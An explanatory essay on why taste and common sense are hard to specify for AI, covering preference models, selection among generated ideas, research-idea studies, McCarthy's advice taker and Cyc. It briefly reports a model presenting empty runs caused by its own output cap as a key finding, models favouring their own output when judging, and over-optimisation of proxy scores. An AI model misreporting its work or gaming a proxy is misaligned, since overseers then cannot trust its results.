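# Taste and Common Sense in AI: Why They Are Hard to Specify, and Whether Common Sense Can Be Trusted

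## What taste and common sense mean, and why they are asked of AI

Suppose an editor has ten drafts of a short story, written by the same language model to the same brief. A program can find the draft with spelling mistakes, the one that exceeds the word limit, and perhaps the one in which a character who died earlier is alive again. The editor still has to pick one of the seven competent drafts that remain, and the program can't help because none of them has anything wrong with it.

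The editor now needs taste, the ability to tell better from worse work where no rule or quick check settles the matter. Common sense consists of the beliefs and judgements that people hold without argument and expect others to share. People use taste to rank acceptable options and common sense to rule out absurd ones, often before noticing that they were options. In an example from Penn Engineering's *The Commonalities of Common Sense*, a driver stuck in traffic does not consider driving on the sidewalk. People also expect every adult to have common sense but only some to have taste, so they tend to take questions of taste to an expert and questions of common sense to people in general.

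In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the editor's task on a large scale. They had 20 language models answer creative writing prompts and used software to screen out the roughly 15% of answers that had bad grammar, factual slips or ignored the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative. From these scores they built 1,800 pairs of texts and tested whether AI systems could pick the better text in each pair. Reward models, which developers train to score text roughly as people would, reach 95% on a benchmark of safety, factual errors and instruction-following. On these pairs, the standard kind averaged about 53%, where chance is 50%. (Two rows of the results are identical to the last digit, probably a copying error, so the average is approximate.) One model of another design,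 which writes out its reasoning before it chooses, got 81.8% of the English pairs right, though two others of that design got only 56.8% and 62.5%. So a system can be very good at finding errors and barely better than chance at ranking texts without them, though at least one model ranked them well.

### Why the demand arose

Taste became a talking point as things became easier to make. In February 2026 the investor and essayist Paul Graham predicted that when anyone can make anything, what people choose to make will set them apart. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called taste "a new core skill" that month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, listed it among the things that build the best research teams. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) collected these remarks in *Have good taste?*, along with a dissent from the co-founder of the AI company OthersideAI, who saw no reason why taste should be uniquely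 human and argued that an AI can learn it if it can train on it. None of them offered a measurement, and Altman was promoting recruiting jobs at his own company. There is still a real disagreement about whether AI can learn taste, and the answer depends on whether there is anything suitable to train on.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, collected better evidence by giving models its own staff's work and grading them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the grading rubric on average. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgement.

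One of the failures was of taste. Epoch wanted a graphic in its own style and supplied many examples, but Fable 5.1 crammed in so much information that the result didn't communicate much. An Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. Another failure looks more like a lapse of common sense. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, capped the length of their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about what those models could do, when most people would first have checked the experiment's setup for a fault.

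The boundary does move. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try. But when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November, none met the employee standard.

### Shared, unargued, true

When people call a belief common sense, they usually mean that nearly everyone shares it, that people hold it without argument, and that it is true. The rule against driving on sidewalks has all three properties, or nearly so, but many beliefs have only two.

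Most people in a room of 23 will feel, without working anything out, that it is unlikely that any two of them share a birthday. That belief is shared and unargued, but it is false, because 23 people make 253 pairs and the chance of a match is slightly over one half. Nearly everyone now believes, correctly, that smoking causes lung cancer, but nobody finds it obvious on inspection, and researchers needed large statistical studies to establish it. Someone who grew up beside a tidal estuary may know, without argument, that the sand ahead will be under water within the hour, while the visitors walking out onto it do not.

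A test that scores a machine by its agreement with most people measures shared belief rather than correctness, so a machine would lose a mark for giving the right answer about birthdays, which most people get wrong. Researchers have begun to run surveys to find out how much people's beliefs overlap. Defenders of common sense and sceptics disagree about whether a belief held without argument can count as knowledge.

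### Tacit knowledge

The editor can't pass all of their judgement to a machine by writing it down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, described this limit in his best-known line, "We can know more than we can tell." He argued that people have tacit knowledge, which shows in what they do but which they cannot fully state.

Polanyi (1962) begins *Tacit Knowing* with the example of a cyclist, who can ride even if she has no idea, or quite the wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Recognising a face is similar. People can pick out a friend at a glance, though almost any description they gave would fit millions of others. The British police of the time kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture was still only one clue among others.

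His explanation is that a person recognising a face relies on the features while attending to the whole. Someone who attends to the features instead stops seeing the whole, much as a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. If that is right, an expert who tries to list her criteria is describing things she relied on without attending to them as criteria, and there is no reason to expect her list to be complete.

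Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully state because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to supply what the instructions leave out. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but that knowledge is useless to them until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside. A program that only executes written rules does not fill in what they omit. The Cyc project tried to address this difficulty directly by writing everyday knowledge down as logical statements. Polanyi accepted that someone may yet find out how cyclists balance. Knowledge is tacit when the person who has it cannot state it, but this does not prove that no rule exists or that a machine could not learn the pattern from examples.

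Philosophers of art reached a similar conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) cites Jean-Baptiste Dubos, who pointed out in 1719 that people decide whether a ragout is good by tasting it, not by examining the proportions of its ingredients. David Hume granted that understanding a poem may take a great deal of reasoning, but he held that the reasoning only prepares us for the judgement. In 1949 Arnold Isenberg extended the argument to the reasons critics give. A critic may praise a painting for the wavelike contour of its figures, but no one would agree beforehand that such a contour makes every painting better.

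Isenberg's opponents have answered by weakening the rule. Stephen Davies confines it to a type of work, so that a feature might count in favour only of Hollywood Westerns, or only of romantic symphonies, and John Bender reduces it to a tendency. These changes are reasonable, but a critic would presumably arrive at such a rule by noticing which features go with works she has already found good, so the rule can be no more reliable than those judgements. A rubric for a machine has the same limitation because it summarises somebody's taste.

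### What to score a machine against

People can specify an ability for a machine by writing rules, giving examples of human choices, or scoring results. Each method needs a reference standard, meaning something to score judgements against, such as expert opinion, citations, or a measured result.

Rules work well when checking takes no interpretation. A program can verify the arithmetic of a drug dose, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out, but it takes interpretation to judge whether a doctor's note captured what mattered in a visit, such as a medication that the patient stopped because of side effects. Written criteria can guide that judgment. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) defines taste as the ability to tell good from bad under an explicit rubric of craft, coherence and fit to the brief. But someone still has to decide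 whether a given poster is coherent, and the benchmark relies on experts applying the rubric for its right answers.

Developers can train a model on examples of human choices without putting the standard behind them into words. They still have to decide whose choices to collect, because group averages, individual preferences and expert evaluations are different targets, as *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (2026) argues. For example, developers trained HPSv2.1, an image-scoring model, on more than 640,000 human choices between AI-generated images. On *TASTE* (2026), a set of designers' verdicts on AI-generated graphic design, it matched the majority of five designers only 54.3% of the time, the best result among nine systems.

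Clicks and shares are human choices too, but a builder who treats them as the standard risks mistaking what provokes outrage for what is well made. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used a more considered kind of choice, the record of which journals published which research. They call this record a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the quality one cares about.

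Judging choices by their results takes opinion out of the standard as far as possible. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found points where AI agents working on a task could go in either of two directions, hid everything that happened afterwards, and had other models choose. The right answer was the direction that later passed the tests or met the experiment's objective. The best model scored 59.7%. Guessing would score 25%, because a model had to choose correctly with the options in both orders. This standard is attractive, but it needs a measurable outcome, which the editor's seven drafts don't have. A sound decision can also turn out badly through bad luck or poor execution. Pan and colleagues tried to limit that problem by keeping only cases where the outcome clearly followed from the choice.

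### When the judges disagree

Wherever people supply the standard, a good deal depends on inter-rater agreement: how often independent judges give the same verdict on the same item. The raw percentage flatters them, since two judges tossing coins over accept-or-reject would agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement they observe and $p_e$ the agreement they would expect by chance. Two reviewers who each accept half the papers, and who agree on 60% of them, have a kappa of (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Actual peer reviewers do about that badly. Gong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies that put the figure, on a version of kappa for several judges, at 0.17.

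Pan and colleagues had two reviewers check their answers. They showed the reviewers what had happened after each decision and asked which option was better. Both reviewers gave a verdict on 74 of the 100 questions, and on those they agreed 98.6% of the time (kappa 0.97). Judges agree easily once they have seen the result, so this is weak evidence about whether they would have agreed beforehand.

Low agreement among readers limits how high a machine can score on a test. Suppose 70% of readers prefer the same draft in every pair, and the machine is scored against the choice of one randomly picked reader per pair. Its best strategy is to choose the majority's favourite every time, which would score about 70%.

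*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that seven reward models all scored between 60.0% and 68.7% on everyday subjective tasks, though their scores on a benchmark of correctness ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%. The paper concludes that human preferences split roughly 70 to 30. That may be true, but the scores would also cluster below 70% if all seven models had the same blind spot. To find out, researchers would need to ask several people about each item and count their answers.

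Taking a majority vote raises the limit on how accurately preferences can be predicted. If each of five readers independently has a 70% chance of preferring draft A, the majority will prefer A about 84% of the time. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators ranked it the same way and the scores differed by at least a point. This makes the answers more dependable but discards the close calls, where one would most like to know whether a machine has taste.

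However, we can't tell from a vote why readers split. A may be better and three readers in ten missed it, or people may want different things from a story and there is no further fact to miss. A machine with perfect judgement in the first case and a machine that only predicts the majority in the second would both score 70% against single readers. Asking the same readers again a month later would help tell these cases apart, because carelessness varies from one sitting to the next and a settled preference mostly does not.

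### From choices to scores

A preference model learns from pairwise choices to predict which of two items people will prefer. The usual form gives each item a score $r$ and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If draft A has a score of 2 and draft B a score of 1, the gap is 1, and the probability that a reader prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The 70-to-30 split corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them, and a score of 2 means nothing on its own.

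Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reader's choice. If the model gave A 73% and the reader picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the reader picks B, it is 1.31, and the scores shift further. In practice, a neural network computes $r$ from the text itself, so it can score drafts that nobody has compared.

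A single score is convenient, but it hides disagreement among readers. Suppose half the readers love an experimental draft and the other half hate it and prefer a conventional one. Their choices split evenly, so the two drafts get the same score, as they would if no reader could tell them apart. The formula also fixes how preferences combine. If readers prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the model has to predict that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if real readers choose differently.

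## Choosing one good idea from a thousand

A preference model can score text that nobody has read, so a developer can have a language model write a thousand drafts and keep the one with the highest score. It is tempting to use the same method for harder problems, such as reversing climate change or curing a cancer. A model can easily produce a thousand suggestions, and although most will be old, unworkable or too minor to matter, a handful may be good. If so, results are limited by how well anyone can pick out the few ideas worth pursuing, rather than by how many a model can produce.

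A model can also choose among ideas while it is still generating them. It proposes three solutions, chooses the most interesting, writes three variations on it, chooses again, and continues for ten rounds. People do something similar on a long walk, when they let their minds wander and drop most of the ideas that come up. In one informal trial, the person who built this loop thought it never reached a great idea. The model's judgement may not have been at fault, since it may never have proposed a great idea to choose.

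Still, mistakes in such a loop add up quickly. A judge that picks the best of three options 60% of the time will get ten choices in a row right in about 0.6% of runs. A judge that is right 90% of the time will do so in about 35%. A run can end well without ten perfect choices, but with a judge only a little better than chance, it will follow a mostly random path.

### Three good ideas in a thousand

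Even a judge that is right 90% of the time can accept mostly bad ideas when good ones are rare. Suppose 3 ideas in 1,000 are good, and the judge accepts 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. On average, it accepts 2.7 of the 3 good ideas and 99.7 of the 997 bad ones, so fewer than 3 of the roughly 102 ideas it accepts are good.

In general, if a fraction $g$ of all ideas are good, and the judge accepts a fraction $s$ of the good ones and $f$ of the bad ones, then

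$$\text{share of accepted ideas that are good} = \frac{gs}{gs + (1-g)f}$$

For half the accepted ideas to be good, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so $f$ must fall to 0.003 × 0.9 / 0.997, or about 0.27%. The judge can then accept only about one in 370 bad ideas. Accepting every good idea would hardly help, because 3 good ideas among 103 accepted is still under 3%. Generating 10,000 ideas wouldn't help either, because the judge would accept ten times as many bad ideas along with ten times as many good ones.

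The judge still helps, because it cuts the number of ideas to read by 90% and makes good ideas about nine times as common among those that remain. A second judge of the same quality would cut the 102 ideas to about 12, of which 20% would be good, and a third would leave about 3, of which 69% would be good. But this works only if the judges make their mistakes independently. Three copies of one model would tend to approve the same bad ideas, so most of the 102 would pass all three.

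### The highest score

Accepting and rejecting is a crude use of a judge that can rank. Suppose instead that it gives every idea a score, and that scores and true quality both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 such scores lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, and the relation is a straight line, the expected true quality of the winning idea is

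$$\rho \times 3.24$$

| Correlation of score with quality | Expected quality of the top scorer | Share of ideas that such an idea beats | Ideas a perfect judge would need to do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | 98.8% | a little over 50 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 83% | fewer than 4 |

If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the ideas' true quality, its pick from a thousand ideas will be worse on average than a perfect judge's pick from four. About one time in six, it will be worse than an average idea. Generating more ideas doesn't help much. The highest of a million scores lies about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the same judge would pick an idea that is, on average, about 1.46 standard deviations above the mean in quality. It could do as well with the original thousand if its correlation rose to 0.45.

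These figures overstate how well the judge performs, because they assume that the correlation holds all the way to the top of the list. A score is a proxy, and an idea may score high because of whatever the proxy gets wrong. Suppose that 1 idea in 200 contains a turn of phrase that the judge rewards so heavily that the idea outscores every idea without it. These ideas are no better or worse than the others on average, and the correlation among the others is 0.7.

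When the judge chooses from ten ideas, the phrase seldom appears in any of them, and the expected quality of the idea it picks is about 1.0. With 50 ideas, the expected quality rises to about 1.2. With 1,000, about five ideas will contain the phrase, and the judge will almost certainly pick one of them. It is then in effect choosing the best of five, so the expected quality drops to about 0.8.

Researchers call this over-optimisation. Training a model on the score can make it worse than selection does, because the model learns to put the phrase in every idea rather than including it only by chance.

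### Research ideas before and after the work

Two experiments provide the best direct evidence on whether ideas that look good turn out well. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, write one research idea each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, produced ideas on the same seven topics. A language model then rewrote both sets in a common style so that the writing would not reveal their source, and 79 researchers reviewed the ideas blind.

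On a scale of 1 to 10, reviewers gave the machine's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the people's ideas 4.84. They also found the machine's ideas more exciting (5.19 against 4.55) and slightly less feasible, though the difference in feasibility was small enough to be chance.

Of the 4,000 rough ideas the system generated on each topic, only about 200 were distinct, which left far fewer to choose from. When Si chose by hand which of the system's ideas to submit, their overall scores averaged 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the ideas the system ranked highest. With 49 ideas in each group, this difference is only suggestive, but we would expect it if the system were better at producing ideas than at ranking them.

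For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 others and randomly assigned each an idea from either a person or an AI. Each recruit spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a four-page paper about it. When blind reviewers scored the papers, the AI ideas' scores had dropped significantly more than the human ideas' scores on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The human ideas now scored higher on many of these measures.

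So reviewers reading a proposal overrated the machine's ideas relative to the people's. Ideas were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that the machine's went to weaker researchers. But 43 projects is a small sample, the model is now old, and the final verdict was still reviewers' judgment rather than a measured result. If each test takes 100 hours, as in this experiment, testing the 102 ideas that the weak judge accepted in the earlier example would take more than 10,000 hours, or about five working years, and would find fewer than three good ones.

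*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a much larger and more recent survey, without the execution stage. In it, 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science judged ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They returned 25,139 sets of ratings on how novel, feasible and likely to be true each idea was, and how willing they were to adopt it. Automated judges, including the strongest models, agreed only weakly with the experts. Giving the models relevant literature or telling them to act as a scientist helped very little.

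Training on the ratings helped more. A fairly small model trained this way beat the leading models by up to 27% and, by Evans's account, matched the consistency of human peer reviewers. That is progress in imitating experts, but peer reviewers agree with one another so little that matching their consistency is a low bar. The scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued probability over novelty, so a model that imitates them well will mark down an unfamiliar idea even when it is right.

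The survey also counts against the claim that judgement is the only bottleneck. Even a good judge can select only from the ideas proposed, and models that do not reason before answering kept producing similar ones. Reasoning models produced a wider range, but no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that some expected effect does not exist), while people did so more freely.

### Models judging their own work

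Epoch AI tested models on the group's own work, letting them make choices as well as produce the output. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks, from graphic design to research planning. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each of the six models got roughly the context a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and made one attempt per task without human help. Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

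Newer models did better in November, but unevenly. Graders at Epoch marked the work by hand. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an employee would.

In the research tasks, the models made little use of their ability to generate ideas. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to human work that Epoch's staff judged to be better, though the staff may have favoured their own organisation's way of doing things too. If the staff were right, this preference is a serious fault in a judge. A judge that overrates its own ideas treats all of them as if they contained the over-rewarded phrase,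 so a better human idea will tend to lose to them, and it becomes more likely to lose as the model generates more.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce a model's bias towards its own output and sometimes increased it. The obvious precaution is to use a different model as the judge, but two models trained on similar data may have similar preferences.

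### Where a program can check the answer

Judging matters much less when a program can reliably reject every wrong answer. Then $f$ in the formula above is zero, so every accepted idea is good, no matter how rare good ideas are. A model that makes a million failed attempts at a proof wastes only computing time.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the Lean version in November, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. Checking that each step followed from the last required no taste, but experts still had to decide whether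 the statement in Lean was the one physicists care about, because a computer can also confirm a proof of a different statement.

People had chosen this problem long before the AI proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute put it on its list of Millennium Prize problems in 2000, with a million-dollar prize, and the physicists Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description. The AI proof settles the existence of the theory and leaves open the other half, the "mass gap". Whether a person or a model decided to attempt it, experts had already declared the question important. A machine might have been able to think of the question itself, but the proof is evidence about solving problems and provides little evidence about choosing them.

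Checks are usually weaker outside mathematics. Software, for example, can pass its tests and still fail its users. Search can still work well with a weaker check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of a language model. An agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used benchmark scores to improve on its earlier attempts. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

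This result is strong evidence against the idea that research always needs an expert's sense of direction. Over-optimisation doesn't easily explain it, because the best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents relied on people who had already decided which failures mattered and built the benchmarks to measure them.

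A measurable target is not always enough to find a good idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether models could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Even with experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the models' best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains. This figure comes from a comparison with a single paper, and another might have given a different result. But a searcher can use a score only to compare the ideas it has already tried, so if none of them is close to the right one, it needs something else to guide its search.

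### Whether taste will remain a human advantage

Paul Graham, Greg Brockman and others who praise taste expect people to keep providing this kind of guidance. RealClearBooks' *Why Tech Bros Are Now Obsessed with Taste* (2026) quotes a post by Graham: "In the AI age, taste will become even more important." This view rests on the sensible economic argument that when one ingredient of good work becomes cheap, people will pay more for the ingredients that are still scarce. But the argument applies to taste only if good judgement stays scarce, and it may not.

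In *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, Su (2026) makes two objections to the prediction that taste will remain a human advantage. One is that people keep changing what they mean by taste. They said that machines lacked it because machines could write code but not design an interface, and when the interfaces improved, they said that machines didn't know which apps people want. If taste means whatever AI can't yet do, the prediction is true by definition and therefore empty. The other objection is that some people don't say what they mean by taste, though Su suspects they mean a quality that no machine could have.

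The other objection grants that taste is a real ability, such as knowing what product the public will love. Su accepts that someone with Steve Jobs's taste would become more powerful as AI improves. But in Su's experience with product managers, most people who believe they have such taste do not, and the question for them is whether they choose better than AI. Some readers of the original posts made a similar point by joking about Silicon Valley's own bland style, according to *Is taste a 'new core skill'?* (2026).

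Su offers no measurements, and the comparison with "prompt engineering", a skill that people once expected to become a lasting profession, shows only that such forecasts can fail. The objection is still a good one, because it turns a claim about people in general into one about a particular person and model. The blog post *Taste Is Not a Moat* adds that the comparison between person and model changes every few months, as the default output of AI improves. A designer can therefore lose an advantage even if their taste stays the same.

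However, a person can be useful without being a better judge than the model. Suppose the person's scores and the model's scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and their mistakes are unrelated. The average of the two scores then has a correlation of about 0.63, which raises the expected quality of the best-scoring idea in 1,000 from 1.62 to 2.05. If the model's correlation rises to 0.9 and the person's stays at 0.5, the best possible weighting of the two reaches only about 0.91, so the person's opinion adds very little, at least as a forecast of quality.

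There is some evidence that people are still better than AI at choosing research questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This advantage may shrink, as other human advantages over AI have.

Schaffner and Torgler (2026), in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, defend a human role on different grounds. They say that accountable judgement remains scarce, and they want researchers to record which alternatives they rejected and when they overrode a machine. They concede that AI can also generate plausible critiques and justifications, so they would test researchers by changing an assumption or presenting a failed replication. A scientist can answer for a choice this way even if a model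 would have chosen better. Accountability may therefore be a good reason to keep people in charge of research, but it does not make their taste better than a model's.

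## Cyc and the question tests: two attempts to specify common sense

Carrying out a good research idea takes knowledge that the written plan mostly leaves out. Researchers don't write down that samples thaw if the freezer loses power, or that a volunteer who has gone home can't fill in the afternoon questionnaire, because people already know such things. A developer who wants a machine to know them can try to write them all down, or can ask the machine questions to see whether it has learned them some other way.

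### A program that takes advice

*Programs with Common Sense* (1960), by the computer scientist John McCarthy, is the best-known early proposal for writing down common-sense facts. McCarthy presented the paper at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958. It describes a program called the advice taker, which users would improve by giving it facts in a formal language, without needing to know much about how it worked. Programs of the time consisted mainly of commands, which have to come in the right order. The order matters much less for facts, and a program can combine a new fact with those it already has.

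McCarthy said that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and already knows. By this definition, common sense is an ability to draw conclusions, so a program full of false or eccentric beliefs could have it.

His example is a trip to the airport. He is at his desk at home, his car is at home too, and he wants to be at the airport. The program starts from facts such as these, where at(x, y) means that x is at y:

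$$\text{at}(I,\text{desk}),\quad \text{at}(\text{desk},\text{home}),\quad \text{at}(\text{car},\text{home}),\quad \text{at}(\text{home},\text{county}),\quad \text{at}(\text{airport},\text{county})$$

A general rule adds that if x is at y, and y is at z, then x is at z. Two further facts are that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. The rule for driving is

$$\text{drivable}(x),\ \text{at}(y,x),\ \text{at}(z,x),\ \text{at}(\text{car},y),\ \text{at}(I,\text{car}) \rightarrow \text{can}(\text{go}(y,z,\text{driving}))$$

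With the county for x, home for y and the airport for z, the rule is that he can drive from home to the airport if the county is drivable, home and the airport are both in it, the car is at home and he is at the car. A similar rule shows that he can walk from the desk to the car, and another shows that going to a place puts him there. The program links these steps until they reach the goal. Its last deduction is a command, do(go(desk, car, walking)), which it executes.

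The argument needs 16 premises. McCarthy thought a machine able to find its way around would already have nearly all of them in memory, apart from the goal and his present location. He deliberately left out facts like "one can drive from my home to the airport", because nobody remembers a separate fact for every pair of places. With 100 places in the county, there would be 9,900 such facts, counting each direction separately.

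The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, told McCarthy that his proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He asked why the program should conclude that the traveler must walk to his car, when a taxi might be cheaper or it might be better to cancel the flight. The premises contained nothing about the time, the distance or the speed of the car. Bar-Hillel also doubted that any program could pick out, from all the facts in the universe, those that matter to a given problem.

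McCarthy replied that he had meant the example to help people think about reasoning, not to serve as a practical travel planner. The logic was supposed to be faultless, but he could not guarantee the premises. He also argued that even this small example contained all the conceptual difficulties, and that adding detail would be easy once someone had solved them. He was largely right about the difficulties, but adding detail turned out not to be easy.

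### Exceptions, and things that stay the same

The driving rule fails if the battery is flat. Its author can add a condition that the battery is charged, but the driver may also have lost the keys, a neighbour's van may be blocking the drive, or the police may have closed the road. The exceptions have exceptions too. A flat battery doesn't matter if the neighbour has jump leads, unless the neighbour is out.

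McCarthy later called this the qualification problem: no one can list everything that could stop an ordinary rule from applying. Even a complete list would be little help, because the program would have to rule out every exception before every trip. In an example McCarthy liked, it would have to check that nobody had put a potato in the exhaust pipe, while people start their cars without checking.

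An obvious fix is to let the program assume that nothing is wrong until it learns otherwise. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. A program that has deduced "I can drive" cannot withdraw that conclusion when told about the battery. From the late 1970s, McCarthy and others developed logics that let a program withdraw conclusions, but these logics need some way to choose between conflicting assumptions. Suppose a warning light is on, but a mechanic passed the car this morning. Cars with warning lights normally have a fault, and cars that have just passed an inspection normally don't. Knowing what is normally true doesn't settle which assumption to drop.

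To drive, McCarthy also needs the car to still be at home when he reaches it. Walking across a house doesn't move a car, but none of the 16 premises includes that fact. The example works only because its facts have no dates. The program still treats "I am at the desk" as true after deducing that he will be at the car.

Suppose the programmer fixes this by tying each fact to a moment. The program then needs rules for what walking leaves unchanged, such as where the car and the desk are and whether the county is drivable. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. The number of rules grows quickly. With 20 actions and 50 facts, there are 1,000 combinations of action and fact. If each action changes two facts, 40 rules describe changes and 960 cover facts that stay the same.

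In *Axioms for the airport problem* (1983), an updated version of the example, McCarthy avoided some of these rules by treating the desk's location as permanent. He noted that he would otherwise need "frame axioms" to state that the desk stays in place. The assumption is reasonable for a desk, but it fails if someone moves it.

A single default, that everything stays as it was unless an action changes it, can replace the 960 rules. The programmer then has to specify what each action changes, including its side effects. Driving to the airport moves the car, the coat on the back seat and the passport in the coat, but not a passport left on the desk. Most drivers could say whether each of these objects moved, though they would not have thought about them beforehand.

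### Writing it all down

In July 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down everyday knowledge on a much larger scale than McCarthy's example. He had built programs that used rules of thumb to look for new ideas in mathematics and other fields. They made promising discoveries early on and then stalled. Lenat concluded that they lacked the background knowledge that people bring to a problem. He began Cyc, whose name comes from "encyclopedia", at a research consortium called MCC, and at the end of 1994 the project became a company, Cycorp.

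Cyc was meant to hold what encyclopedias leave out, so its name, taken from "encyclopedia", is slightly misleading. Lenat (1995) gave some examples. People eat only while awake. Someone's nose is usually visible, but their heart is not. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Writers don't bother to state such things, and a listener might be offended to be told them.

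These examples differ from Polanyi's cyclist, who can't explain how she keeps her balance. Anyone can say, if asked, that eating requires being awake. At least some common sense goes unsaid only because nobody needs to say it, so Lenat's plan was not hopeless from the start.

Cyc's staff wrote in a language called CycL. An assertion in CycL begins with a relation and then lists the things it relates. The obituary *Doug Lenat (1950-2023)* (2023), for example, records his death as the relation dateOfDeath followed by his name and the date. General knowledge needs variables. In a simplified imitation of CycL, the assertion about eating might read:

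`(implies (and (isa ?E Eating) (performedBy ?E ?P)) (awakeDuring ?P ?E))`

In English, if E is an event of eating and P is the one doing it, then P is awake during E. Someone also has to define Eating, performedBy and awakeDuring by relating them to other terms, which need definitions too.

A statement can be true in one setting and false in another, so Cyc places each assertion in a context called a microtheory. Count Dracula is a vampire in a microtheory for the novel, but vampires don't exist in a microtheory for the real world. Cyc can therefore contain contradictions, as long as the program doesn't use conflicting microtheories at the same time. In CycL, the relation "ist", for "is true in", links a statement to its microtheory.

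A microtheory can inherit assertions from a more general one, so they don't have to be entered again. A microtheory for *Dracula*, for example, can inherit the fact that people have to be awake to eat. But whoever writes the microtheory must decide which everyday facts the vampires contradict, which is much like deciding what an action leaves unchanged.

Accounts of the project's size differ a little. Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc*, puts it at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years over 40 years. The passage from Liu's essay in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) has about 30 million assertions. "Assertions" is the safer word because an assertion can be a single fact instead of an if-then rule. Earlier counts of about 1 million assertions in 1994 and about 24.5 million in 2017 are consistent with this total. Estimates of the labour up to 2017 range from well over 1,000 person-years to about 2,000.

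Taken at face value, Liu's totals come to about $7 per assertion. Each person would have written about 15,000 assertions a year, which is seven or eight per working hour. That seems fast for careful logic, so software may have generated or imported many of the assertions.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that completing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. If Cyc did take 2,000 person-years, he was about right on the labour. By 2017 Cyc had nearly 100 times as many assertions as his minimum number of rules, though the two counts may not measure the same thing, and it still wasn't complete. The only way anyone had to tell how much knowledge would be enough was to keep adding it and see whether the program began to learn for itself.

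### What Cyc did, and whether it failed

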